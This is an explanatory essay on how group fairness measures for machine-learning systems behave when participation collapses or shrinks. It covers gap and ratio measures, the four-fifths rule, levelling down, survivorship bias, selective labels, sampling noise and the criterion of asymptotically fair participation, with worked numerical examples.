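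The gap between two groups' participation rates shrinks when both rates fall by the same proportion. It stays constant only when both groups lose the same number of percentage points. If A's rate fell from 60% to 21% and B's from 40% to 1%, the gap would still be 20 points, although almost no one in B would still be participating. The ratio of the two rates would show B's decline, because B's rate would fall from 67% of A's to about 5%.

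Comparing individuals instead of groups gives a different result. Speicher and colleagues favour indices that split into two parts: inequality between groups, calculated as if every member received the group's average benefit, and inequality within groups. In the example, their index covers all 20,000 potential members, with a benefit of 1 for taking part and 0 for not taking part. At the start the index is 0.5, with 0.02 between groups and 0.48 within them. After 20 steps it is about 86. The part between groups has not changed. The whole increase is within groups, because a few people in each group now have a benefit that nearly everyone else lacks.

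An inequality index can register a joint collapse if it covers individuals and includes the people who left. This works here because each person either takes part or doesn't, so the index depends only on the overall participation rate. But the index is undefined once everyone has left, because the mean benefit is then zero. Speicher and colleagues therefore require at least one person to have a positive benefit. The ratio of two groups' participation rates is also undefined when both reach zero.

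### The four-fifths rule

The best-known ratio test is the four-fifths rule in US employment law. Under the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), federal agencies compare the percentage of applicants an employer selects from each race, sex or ethnic group. They generally treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the hiring procedure disproportionately harms that group.

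Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and hires 500 from one and 450 from the other. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, and their ratio is 90%, so the employer passes. If it later hires only 50 and 45 from the same number of applicants, the ratio is still 90%. The ratio is also 90% if only 100 people from each group apply and the employer hires 50 and 45 of them. Hires fall by nine tenths in both cases, in the first because selection rates fell and in the second because fewer people applied.

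The guidelines include exceptions that matter when the applicant pool shrinks. A ratio above four fifths can still count as adverse impact if the employer has discouraged applicants "disproportionately on grounds of race, sex, or ethnic group". This covers people who never applied, but only if one group was discouraged more than another. A ratio below four fifths may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Selection rates of 50% and 35% are clearly different with 1,000 applicants per group, but with 20 per group they mean ten hires against seven, which could easily be chance. A collapse in applications from both groups can therefore weaken the evidence against an employer whose ratio is below four fifths. When numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider a longer period, but they still compare rates between groups.

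The rule's future is in doubt. In an opinion dated June 9, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race. The opinion acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the rescission has gone to the White House for review,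 but there were no reports of a final rule by early December. Rescission would not end liability for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

### Two distinctions, four cases

Chen and colleagues conclude from their thought experiment that a definition of fairness must consider long-term behaviour. But their criterion differs in two ways from a comparison of groups at one step. It covers the long run, and it uses each group's own level of participation. A measure can have either feature, both or neither, which gives four kinds of measure. The table applies one example of each kind to the collapse from 6,000 and 4,000 users.

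| Kind of measure | Example | Result in the joint collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, relative | B's participation rate is at least 60% of A's today | Passes at every step |
| Long-run, relative | B's rate as a fraction of A's tends to at least 60% | Passes |
| Snapshot, level | Every group's participation rate is at least 30% today | Passes at steps 0 and 1, fails from step 2 |
| Long-run, level | Every group's participation rate tends to at least 30% | Fails |

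Applying a relative measure to the long run still doesn't reveal that every group is shrinking. Zhang and colleagues propose matching the ratio of settled headcounts to the ratio of arrivals. Suppose group A has 1,000 arrivals per step, group B has 500, and both have a retention rate of 0.9. They settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. If the service gets worse and both retention rates fall to 0.1, they settle at about 1,111 and 556. Both headcounts are 89% lower, but their ratio is still 2 to 1, the same as the ratio of arrivals.

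A snapshot of levels shows the decline if someone has set a minimum, but it may give little warning. Two services might each have 6,000 users from a group with 10,000 potential members, and each retain 80% of their users per step. One gains 1,200 newcomers per step, replacing the 1,200 who leave, and stays at 6,000. The other gains none and has 69 users after 20 steps. Today they have the same participation rate, the same retention rate and, if people leave only because of errors, the same loss, so telling them apart also requires data on arrivals.

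Whether we can see a joint collapse at all depends on whether we measure each group's level or only the differences between groups. The time horizon affects how early we can see it. The thought experiment supports measuring levels more directly than it supports taking a long-run view.

### Does a joint collapse satisfy the earlier criterion?

Chen and colleagues say that a joint collapse satisfies "the condition of disparity amplification". Disparity amplification is the name of a failure, not a condition, so the claim depends on what Hashimoto and colleagues required to avoid it. The paper by Hashimoto and colleagues contains two possible requirements.

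One is their definition of unfairness, which they call representation disparity and define as low average loss combined with high loss for some group. If both groups have a loss of 20%, the average is also 20%, so there is no representation disparity no matter how many people leave. Chen and colleagues are right under this definition. They are also right that the groups' shares stay constant.

The other candidate is the highest loss of any group in any round, which Hashimoto and colleagues try to control. This is an absolute level. If users leave in proportion to the errors they meet, a 20% decline per step with no newcomers means a loss of 20% in both groups. An operator with a limit of 10% would see a violation in the first round. By this standard, a joint collapse caused by bad service is a failure, and the claim is wrong.

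Even so, a limit on loss does not keep groups from shrinking. Suppose both groups have a constant loss of 5%, users again leave in proportion to errors, and nobody new arrives. After 100 steps, A has fallen from 6,000 users to about 36 and B from 4,000 to about 24. A lower loss slows the decline, but without new arrivals, any constant loss above zero eventually empties the service. Hashimoto and colleagues rule this out by assuming constant arrivals.

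A joint collapse also makes the statistics behind the loss limit less reliable. Each group's share of the data stays the same, but the total amount tends to zero, which is just as damaging as a vanishing share. Hashimoto and colleagues' stability analysis does not cover this problem because it assumes a population large enough for sampling noise to be negligible. With 4,000 users in B and one decision per user, an operator can estimate a 20% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 46 users the margin is about 12 points, so a measured gap between the groups, or the absence of one, is very weak evidence of how their true error rates compare.

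### When participation can reach zero

Whether total collapse is possible depends mostly on where newcomers come from. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each group gains a fixed number of newcomers at every step, so its size can't fall below that number. Each group also starts at that size, so it can't become smaller than it was at launch.

Chen and colleagues' own model does not allow the collapse they describe either. It follows each potential user separately. A participant who gets a correct prediction always stays, one who gets a wrong prediction stays with a small probability ε, and a person who is not taking part joins with a small probability, a. The worst a model can do is to get every prediction wrong. The expected participation rate at the next step is then

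ρ(t+1) = ε × ρ(t) + a × (1 − ρ(t))

which settles at a / (1 + a − ε). If both probabilities are 0.05, the rate settles at 5%. It is low, but it isn't zero, and no sequence of models can push it to zero as long as a and ε are positive. The thought experiment still works as a test of definitions, since a definition of fairness should give sensible answers for cases outside one model. It just doesn't describe a risk in the system that Chen and colleagues go on to simulate.

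Total collapse becomes possible when arrivals depend on the people already there. Chen and colleagues mention that satisfied users may recommend a device to others. If each current user brings in g new ones per step on average, the headcount equation becomes

N(t+1) = N(t) × (r + g)

where r is still the retention rate. The headcount grows if r + g is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. With r = 0.7 and g = 0.1, it falls by 20% per step, as in the original example. Better retention and more recommendations are interchangeable here, so a service with loyal users can die because nobody recommends it, and one with disloyal users can thrive on publicity.

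A few independent arrivals keep the headcount from reaching zero. If ten people per step also join without a recommendation, the headcount settles at 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50. In practice, a collapse to a low floor may be as bad as a total one, because an operator with fixed costs will probably close a service that has fallen from 6,000 users to 50, which ends every group's participation at once.

A service can also run out of people to recruit. Suppose a group has 10,000 potential members. At each step, 10% of those who have never tried the service join, 90% of existing users stay, and nobody who has left comes back. The headcount is 1,000 after one step and 1,800 after two, and it peaks at about 3,870 after nine or ten. It then falls to fewer than 300 after 50 steps and eventually to zero, even though the recruitment and retention rates never change. During the first nine steps, even a level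 measure shows only growth, although the group will eventually collapse unless retention improves or former users return.

### What could make service worse for everyone

These collapses can all happen without loss rising, but several mechanisms could raise it for every group at once. The most direct is a shrinking supply of data. Chen and colleagues describe a benign loop in which good predictions attract users, whose data improve the predictions further, until loss tends to zero and participation to 1 in every group. The same loop can run in reverse, with poor predictions driving users away and leaving less data to improve the predictions.

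Suppose that loss falls as the total number of users, N, grows, and equals 0.10 + 500/N for both groups, up to a maximum of 1. At each step, the share of users who leave equals the loss, and each user brings in 0.15 new ones. As long as the loss is below its maximum, the next headcount is 1.05 × N − 500. The service stays the same size at exactly 10,000 users. Otherwise, its distance from 10,000 increases by 5% per step, so it grows if it starts above that number and shrinks if it starts below.

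If the service starts just below the threshold, with 5,700 users in A and 3,800 in B, the decline is slow at first. The total takes 48 steps to fall from 9,500 to below 5,000, while the loss rises only from about 15% to 20%. The decline then accelerates, and only about 29 users remain by step 62. The split stays 60 to 40 throughout, and the two groups have identical losses at every step, so the service satisfies equal loss perfectly. It still loses nearly all its users because it has too little data to serve anyone well. These figures are invented, and a real operator could weaken the loop by buying data or using records from former users.

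Training on a model's own outputs is another possible cause. As users leave, an operator may make up for the lost data with text or speech that an earlier model generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that repeated training on such material degrades a model, and that rare features of the original data disappear first. A minority's accent or dialect is likely to be among those features, so a gap between groups might open before performance falls for everyone, and a relative measure could give an early warning. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when generated data was added to the original data instead of replacing it.

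Health insurance provides a better-documented kind of unravelling, which works through prices instead of errors. Suppose people's expected yearly costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, nobody will pay more than their own expected cost, and an insurer sets each year's premium at the average expected cost of its current members. The first premium is $5,000, so the half with lower expected costs leave. The remaining members cost $7,500 on average, so that becomes the next premium, and half of them leave. Membership continues to halve every year. Everyone is charged the same premium in any given year, but if groups A and B have the same spread of costs and start with 6,000 and 4,000 members, they have only about six and four left after ten years.

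Real pools rarely unravel this completely, because people will pay extra for protection against risk. If everyone is willing to pay 20% more than their expected cost, the process stops with about 29% of the members still insured.

*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) studies a real case at Harvard University, which changed its contributions in the mid-1990s so that employees had to pay much more of the extra cost of its most generous health plan. Younger employees, who tend to have lower medical costs, left the plan, its premium rose, and more people left. Harvard dropped the plan within three years. The study compares people by age because age predicts cost, but it examines the harm from competition between plans, not whether the plan served different social groups equally well, so it can't show what a fairness measure would have found. Participation in insurance as a whole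 did not collapse, since employees could move to Harvard's cheaper plans.

This case also differs from the thought experiment in who leaves first. In adverse selection, low-cost people tend to leave while high-cost people stay. This changes the mix of members, so a comparison by age would have revealed something, unlike a comparison between two groups with similar ages and costs. Groups can collapse together without a disparity appearing between them only if they are alike in whatever drives departures, which is a hard condition for real populations to meet.

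### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have an older argument about measures that improve when people become worse off, which Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be good in at least one respect, even if that requires making the better-off worse off. In one of Parfit's examples, some people can see and others are blind, and blinding the sighted would make people equal without helping anyone. Critics of egalitarianism find it absurd to call that an improvement in any respect.

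Joint collapse is an even harsher case, because the worse-off group loses too. When participation falls from 60% and 40% to almost nothing, someone who measures inequality by the gap must say that things have improved in one respect. Someone who measures it by the ratio need not, since the ratio has stayed the same. Part of the objection therefore depends on which measure an egalitarian adopts. However, measuring by the ratio is still open to the ordinary levelling-down objection. If A's participation rate dropped to 40% while B's stayed at 40%, the ratio would be 1, even though B had gained nothing.

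The philosopher Larry Temkin defends the egalitarian answer that equality is one value among several, so an outcome can be more equal but much worse overall. He accepts that there is something good about the equality of a world where everyone is blind, but he doesn't conclude that anyone should bring that world about, because welfare matters too. On this view, a gap that shrinks during a joint collapse isn't a problem in itself, but it is a mistake to treat the gap as a complete assessment. An operator who accepts this reasoning needs to measure level as well as inequality, and to decide how to weigh one against the other.

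Another answer is that group fairness measures exist to detect discrimination, not to assess welfare. A service that treats everyone equally badly may be bad without being discriminatory. US law takes roughly this position, since it prohibits employers from disadvantaging people by race or sex but does not require them to hire anyone. If detecting discrimination is the purpose, a relative measure that stays constant while all groups collapse together is working correctly. This seems right, but it means that good scores on such a measure are not evidence that a system serves people well, or that it will continue to serve them at all.

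Parfit preferred to give up the concern with equality itself. On his Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, because that person is badly off, not because others are better off. Levelling down then has nothing in its favour, because it benefits nobody, and a joint collapse harms both groups. Hashimoto and colleagues' objective is similar in spirit, since lowering the worst group's loss helps the people who are worst served, while raising another group's loss achieves nothing.

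Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that many methods for making models fair reach equality by lowering performance for the better-served groups, sometimes without any gain for the others. They attribute this to defining fairness purely as the absence of a difference. In the previous section, for example, an operator could satisfy equal loss only by raising A's loss from 10% to 20%.

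The four-fifths rule led to a well-known dispute, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam. The city feared liability for disparate impact if it used the results, so it discarded them and promoted nobody, including the people who had earned promotion. This made the groups equal, since each had a promotion rate of zero. The Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would actually have been liable. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the case to show that liability based on effects pushes employers towards decisions by race.

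Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "levelling up" instead. An operator would set a minimum level of performance for every group and try to raise any group below it. This measures how well each group is served rather than the gap between groups, so it rules out serving every group equally badly. It does not by itself stop a group from shrinking. If the operator requires a loss of no more than 25%, a service with a 20% loss and no newcomers meets the requirement when group B starts with 4,000 members, and still meets it when only 46 are left.

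## Who is counted: measuring fairness among those who remain

A minimum standard of service, like most fairness measures, covers only the people who still use the service. If the worst-served people leave, the average for the rest improves even though the operator treats everyone as before. This is survivorship bias, the error of studying only what has come through a selection process. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) illustrates it with a study of successful software start-ups that uses data only on companies still in business. Researchers using such data might credit success to expert founders and large investments, although many failed companies had both.

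Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants. In the first round, the lender approves 600 people in A and 400 in B, and it makes the same decision about each person whenever they reapply. After each round, half of the people it refused give up, and everyone else applies again. Nobody new applies.

| Round | A: applicants | A: approval rate | B: applicants | B: approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
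| 1 | 1,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 40% | 20 points |
| 2 | 800 | 75% | 700 | 57% | 18 points |
| 3 | 700 | 86% | 550 | 73% | 13 points |
| 4 | 650 | 92% | 475 | 84% | 8 points |

The gap among current applicants falls by more than half, but the same 600 and 400 people get loans in every round. As a share of the original 1,000 in each group, the approval rates are still 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. A level measure has the same problem if it covers only current applicants. With a minimum approval rate of 80%, both groups would fail in round 1 and pass in round 4.

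*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) gives a formula that separates the possible causes of such an improvement. The average among the people who remain is the sum of the average in the original population, the effect of a change in who is present, and the effect of a change in how each kind of person fares. For group B in round 4, these terms are 40%, 44 points and zero. The paper applies the formula to prediction errors, but it works for any average if someone recorded who was there at the start.

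Economists have found the same bias in wage data, where people who stop working drop out of the average wage. Juhn (2003) estimated what American men without jobs would have earned. Including them reduced the convergence between Black and white men's wages from 1969 to 1998 by about a third, and the growth in Black men's real wages by about 40%. Most of the convergence was still real in Juhn's estimate, so survivorship bias can exaggerate an improvement without accounting for all of it. *Is the Convergence of the Racial Wage Gap Illusory?* adds that a standard US survey leaves out prisoners, whose numbers were growing.

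### A lender whose applicants can leave

Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of departure under several fairness rules in *Long-term effects of fairness metrics on population dynamics*. They describe the work as preliminary and presented it on 26 May at C-MAS (2026), a workshop on citizen-centric multiagent systems in Paphos, Cyprus.

The simulation follows 1,000 test applicants over five steps. Each belongs to one of two groups and has two numerical features, such as a credit score, that change over time. The lender's model was trained on 4,000 other applicants, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above one half. In a fixed social network, each applicant sees the lender's decisions on ten neighbours, eight from their own group and two from the other.

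Only people whom the lender has just refused can leave, and they do so in any of three cases:

- They would have repaid, and the lender also refused them at the previous step.
- Among their neighbours, the lender refused a larger fraction of their own group than of the other group.
- They would have defaulted, so the refusal was correct.

Dankloff and colleagues count the first two cases as perceived unfairness. They compare a baseline lender, which has no fairness constraint, with lenders that follow demographic parity, equal opportunity or a causal rule. Under the causal rule, a person's chance of approval at a chosen future step must not depend on their group. The long-term unfairness score in the table measures how far the lender's decisions have driven the two groups' outcomes apart, where 0 is perfectly fair.

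| Rule | Still applying at step 5 | Gap in retention at step 5 | Unfairness score, step 1 | Unfairness score, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.0% | 14.0 points | 0.096 | 0.244 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 2.8 points | 0.270 | 0.610 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 0.134 | 0.329 |
| Causal rule | 24.2% | 1.6 points | 0.010 | 0.053 |

More than three quarters of applicants leave under every rule. The causal rule comes closest to a joint collapse. It has the lowest unfairness score at every step, and the groups' retention never differs by more than 3.2 percentage points, but only 25.0% of one group and 23.4% of the other remain at the end.

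The paper attributes "apparent fairness improvements" in the baseline to survivorship bias. The baseline's unfairness score rises from 0.096 to 0.244 during the simulation, so the improvement is only relative to a second run in which nobody could leave and the score was higher. Equal opportunity shows the same pattern. But departures don't always make a lender look fairer. Under demographic parity, the score is worse from step 4 onward when people can leave, and under the causal rule it is almost the same either way.

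### A narrowing gap and a worsening ratio

In the baseline, 70.5% of all applicants remain at step 2, and the groups' retention rates differ by 26.6 points. If the groups are the same size, each rate is 13.3 points from the average, so the rates are 57.2% and 83.8%. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of people if each group began with 500. The group labeled protected in the paper leaves faster.

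| Step | Protected group: still applying | Other group: still applying | Gap | Ratio of staying rates | Ratio of leaving rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 286 (57.2%) | 419 (83.8%) | 26.6 points | 0.68 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 129 (25.8%) | 239 (47.8%) | 22.0 points | 0.54 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 68 (13.6%) | 156 (31.2%) | 17.6 points | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 40 (8.0%) | 110 (22.0%) | 14.0 points | 0.36 | 1.18 |

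Between steps 2 and 5, the retention gap nearly halves, from 26.6 to 14.0 points, but the ratio of the protected group's retention to the other group's worsens from 0.68 (57.2 / 83.8) to 0.36 (8.0 / 22.0). The gap shrinks because the protected group's retention falls by 49.2 points while the other group's falls by 61.8. The ratio worsens because the protected group started with lower retention, so its smaller drop is still a loss of 86% of the people it had at step 2, compared with 74% for the other group.

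This conflict also appears in public health data. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, report that the difference between Black and white infant mortality in the United States fell from 17.1 deaths per 1,000 births in 1950 to 9.1 in 1988, while the Black rate went from 64% above the white rate to 107% above it. Both rates fell, but the white rate fell by a larger proportion. They recommend looking at both the absolute and relative gaps, and regard a smaller absolute gap as some progress even when the relative gap grows. That view makes sense for deaths, where a fall in both rates is good news, but not for retention, where a fall in both rates is the problem.

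As the last column of the table shows, the ratio of leaving rates falls from 2.64 to 1.18 by step 5, when 92% of the protected group and 78% of the other group have left. The disparity therefore appears to shrink if we compare leavers and to grow if we compare stayers. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, argues that this is the usual pattern. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, and the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. In one of Scanlan's examples, a test has failure rates of 20% and 37%. Lowering only the pass mark reduces these rates to 5% and about 13%, which raises the ratio of failure rates from 1.85 to 2.60 and lowers the ratio of pass rates from 1.27 to 1.09.

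A ratio that falls to 0.36 is therefore weak evidence that the lender treated the protected group worse as time went on. The proportion of current applicants who stay for the next step is a better guide. For the protected group it is 57%, 45%, 53% and 59% over the four transitions, and for the other group it is 84%, 57%, 65% and 71%. The ratio of these rates improves from 0.68 to 0.83. The protected group's disadvantage at each step became smaller, but it never disappeared, so it kept compounding. (Even this comparison covers only survivors, who may be better credit risks than the people who left.)

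### How much of the shrinkage is built in

The simulation has no newcomers, so the number of applicants can only fall. People correctly refused because they would default also leave, and the paper doesn't separate them from people who leave because they feel unfairly treated. Whether someone would repay can change from step to step, so even a lender that made no mistakes would keep losing people. If a random 20% of applicants would default at each step, this lender would have about 41% (0.8⁴) of its original applicants left after four decisions.

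The network also causes departures. Suppose the lender refuses 30% of each group at random. If an applicant has two neighbours from the other group and eight from their own, there is a 49% chance that neither of the two was refused and a 94% chance that at least one of the eight was. The chance of both is 46%, so nearly half of refused applicants would conclude that their group is worse off and leave, although the lender refuses both groups equally often. People in both groups make this mistake, which helps to explain why most applicants leave even under the most even-handed rule.

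Some of the disparity is also built into the model, because everyone's features rise by a fixed amount at each step, 0.2 in the protected group and 1.0 in the other. All the data are synthetic, so we can't infer from the results how fast a real lender would lose applicants. Dankloff and colleagues plan to test the model on real data and with other network structures. The results do show that fairness rules can nearly equalize retention without making it high. The conflict between the gap and the ratio is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the model.

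### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even when refused applicants stay, the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could use repayment records to check the model's decision when it rejected someone the loan officers had approved, but had no such records when the model approved someone they had refused.

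The lender in the background section satisfied equal opportunity because it approved 80% of the people who would repay in each group (320 of 400 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B). In practice, it could count the 320 and the 40, but not the 400 and the 50, because those totals include people it rejected. If it used only the people it approved, it would calculate an approval rate of 100% among known repayers in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero.

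In a lending simulation, four learning algorithms that saw outcomes only for accepted applicants ended with true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, even though three of them included some kind of constraint. An algorithm with access to every outcome had a gap of 0.05. The paper's own method, which predicts the missing outcomes and accepts some uncertain applicants to learn about them, had a gap of 0.03.

The missing outcomes also distort estimates of accuracy. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which tests on previously accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the loans a credit model approved would go bad. Among new applicants who represented the whole population, the figure was about 21%. The paper also uses real data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, so the estimates could be checked against the full range of applicants.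 In that data, ignoring refused applicants typically caused a smaller error, about 3.6 percentage points, and assigning them probable outcomes reduced it to 1.3.

Approving loans at random is expensive because some borrowers default, and it reaches only people who apply. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Eutopia* that a group that stops applying altogether supplies no data.

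### Noise in shrinking groups

As a group shrinks, chance has more influence on every rate measured within it. If a lender approves half of each group, and each group has n applicants, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = √(0.5 / n)

The standard error is about 0.022 with 1,000 people per group and 0.16 with 20, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points to 31.

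Sampling noise also tends to inflate the measured gap if an operator records only its size and not which group is ahead, because the recorded gap can't be negative. For two groups with the same true approval rate of 50%, the average recorded gap is 1.8 percentage points with 1,000 people per group and 12.5 points with 20. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds that many common summaries of group disparities are statistically biased in this way because they ignore sampling noise. Shrinking groups can therefore create the appearance of a disparity as well as hide a real one.

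Statistical tests avoid most of these false alarms but miss more real disparities. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, calculates that a standard test would detect a true 5-point disparity 73% of the time with 8,000 patients per group, but only 9% of the time with 500. The median subgroup in its benchmark has 308. If a group shrinks enough, it will pass the test however badly the system treats it. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate that when a system refuses 90% of the whole population, a group needs at least 35 members before refusing all of them is statistically significant.

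In the baseline simulation, 40 people remain in one group and 110 in the other at step 5. If approval rates were near 50%, the gap between them would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The retention gap has a margin of only about 4 points because its denominators are still the original 500 people in each group. The baseline's retention gap of 14.0 points is clearly different from zero, but the gaps under the other three rules, between 1.6 and 3.6 points, are within the margin of error, and the figures don't support ranking those rules by final retention gap. These margins treat applicants as independent, but applicants respond to their neighbours, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

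### What to record instead

The simplest remedy for survivorship bias is a fixed cohort. An operator lists everyone who took part in a certain month and keeps them all in the denominator, even if they leave. In the example at the start of this section, this would have kept the approval gap at 20 points. However, the operator has to start a new cohort regularly to include newcomers.

A cohort of users still leaves out people who never joined, perhaps because they had heard that the service was bad. To include them, the denominator must be all potential members, as in the participation rate ρ, and counting potential members usually requires an outside source such as a census. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago charts earnings this way, comparing Black and white American men aged 25 to 54, including those without work. The estimate of potential members needs its own checks,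 because ρ also falls when a service opens in a new region.

Some quantities have no obvious value for a person who left. We can count a departed applicant as having no loan from this lender, but we can't say whether a speech recognizer would understand a departed user today. In such cases, we can report a range. If 475 of an original 1,000 users remain and the recognizer serves 400 of them well, its success rate for the whole cohort is between 40%, if it would serve none of the other 525 well, and 92.5%, if it would serve all of them well. The width of the range equals the fraction of the cohort that left, so the uncertainty grows as more people leave.

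Records of departures can narrow the range. For each person who leaves, the operator should keep the last few decisions or errors and, where possible, the reason for leaving. In the lending simulation, these records would distinguish correctly refused defaulters from people who had given up on the lender. The operator should also publish each rate with the number of people it is based on. Readers can calculate the gap and both ratios from the two staying rates and the original group sizes, so they needn't rely on the operator's preferred measure.

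For groups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the result as unresolved rather than fair. It suggests collecting more data, combining small groups, or looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how it reaches its decisions. An operator can still examine a decision procedure after it has driven most of a group away.

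## Full participation in the limit: what the asymptotic criterion demands

Chen and colleagues judge a system by each group's participation rate, so the people who left stay in the denominator. Their criterion, asymptotically fair participation, applies to the whole sequence of models that an operator deploys over time. The sequence satisfies it if, for every group,

ρ(t) → 1 almost surely as t → ∞

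"Almost surely" means with probability 1. The chance comes from the behavior of users. As before, a participant always stays after a correct prediction and stays with a small probability ε after a wrong one, and a person who is not taking part joins or returns with a small probability a. (The paper writes α for a, but α is a group's share here.)

The criterion excludes joint collapse because a rate that tends to 1 can't also tend to 0. It also makes the groups equal in the limit without comparing them. If every group's rate is at least 99%, no two groups can differ by more than one percentage point, and as all the rates approach 1, the gaps between them shrink to 0. This works only because 1 is the highest possible rate. If each group only had to reach 30%, one could stay at 30% while another had full participation.

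### What full participation requires

In the paper, each potential user has fixed features and a fixed correct answer, so a model that the operator never changes is always right about a given person or always wrong. If it is always wrong about a fraction e of a group, everyone else in the group eventually joins and never leaves. The people it gets wrong keep joining and leaving, and the fraction of them who are present, m, settles at a / (1 − ε + a), the same level as in a group about whom every prediction is wrong.

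The group's average participation rate is (1 − e) + e × m, which simplifies to

ρ = 1 − e(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + a)

With e = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and a = 0.05, ρ is about 0.905. Nine tenths of the group get perfect service and all take part, along with about 5% of the remaining tenth. Participation is steady and hasn't collapsed, but the system fails the criterion, as it would for any e above zero. An operator who measured errors only among current participants would find an error rate of 0.6%, because most of the people the model gets wrong are absent.

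Participation falls much further if the errors affect different people over time. Suppose the operator keeps retraining, and each new model is wrong about a random tenth of the group. Every participant then has a 9% chance of leaving at each step, and participation settles at about 36%, where departures (9% of those present) equal arrivals (5% of those absent). The fixed model is also wrong about 10% of the group, but participation is 91% because its errors keep driving away the same people.

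For a finite group, a predictor satisfies the criterion if and only if it makes finitely many mistakes about participants. The number of participants is a whole number, so if the participation rate tends to 1, then from some step on everyone takes part and nobody leaves. Each mistake makes a participant leave with probability 1 − ε, so departures can stop for good only if the mistakes stop too. Conversely, once the mistakes stop, nobody leaves, and everyone who is absent eventually joins.

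Some tasks make full participation in the limit impossible. If two people have the same recorded age, education and job, but only one earns more than $50,000 a year, a model that predicts income from those records must be wrong about one of them at every step. That person will keep leaving, however the operator trains the model.

In a very large group, where we can follow averages, the loss only has to tend to zero. When participation is steady, departures equal arrivals:

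ρ × L × (1 − ε) = a × (1 − ρ)

Here L is the loss among current participants. With the same ε and a, 90% participation requires an L of about 0.6%, and 99% requires about 0.06%, or one mistake in roughly 1,800 decisions. Chen and colleagues expect a benign loop of growing participation and improving predictions to drive the loss to zero, but that can happen only in tasks where more data can remove all error.

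How strict the criterion is also depends on how people react to errors. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender system with a majority class of users and a niche class. A correct recommendation to a user raises the chance that users of the same class will come back, and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount. That chance therefore climbs to 1 as long as the system is right about the class more than half the time. Under this rule, full participation is possible even with an error rate of 49%, whereas under Chen and colleagues' rule it requires almost no errors.

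Shashidhar and colleagues also prove that the two classes can't both disappear. That would require a model worse than a coin toss for both, and a recommender that keeps minimizing its average squared error never produces one. But this doesn't guarantee full participation. Both classes stay only under further conditions, for example if their typical features differ enough for the system to tell them apart. Otherwise, if the majority is large enough, the niche class leaves. The paper's records from a commercial music platform, covering about 410 million interactions, show how far a real service can be from full participation. About half of the users who mostly played niche items went 30 days without using the service, as did a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones.

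### No credit for near misses

Suppose an operator can choose between four fixed models. With ε = 0.1 and a = 0.05 as before, the formula gives these long-run participation rates:

| Model | Always wrong about | A: participation | B: participation | Average of −log(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% of A, 40% of B | 98% | 62% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15% of A, 20% of B | 86% | 81% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 30% of A, 30% of B | 72% | 72% | 0.33 |
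| 4 | everyone | 5% | 5% | 2.94 |

All four models fail the criterion, which does not distinguish a system that keeps more than 80% of each group from one that keeps 5%. Comparing gaps would be worse, since models 3 and 4 would tie for first place. An operator choosing between the models needs a scale. Chen and colleagues needed one too, because no method in their experiments had brought every group to full participation by the end of the simulation. Their scale is based on −log(ρ) for each group, which is zero at full participation and grows without limit as the group's rate approaches zero. On this scale, shown in the last column, model 2 is the best.

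Success can also depend on where the groups start. Chen and colleagues note that the criterion is easier to meet if every group starts with high participation, and harder if participation is very uneven at first. This dependence comes from training the models on participants' data. If the models were fixed in advance, the effect of the starting point would fade under the same rule for staying and leaving, because 5% of absent people join at every step.

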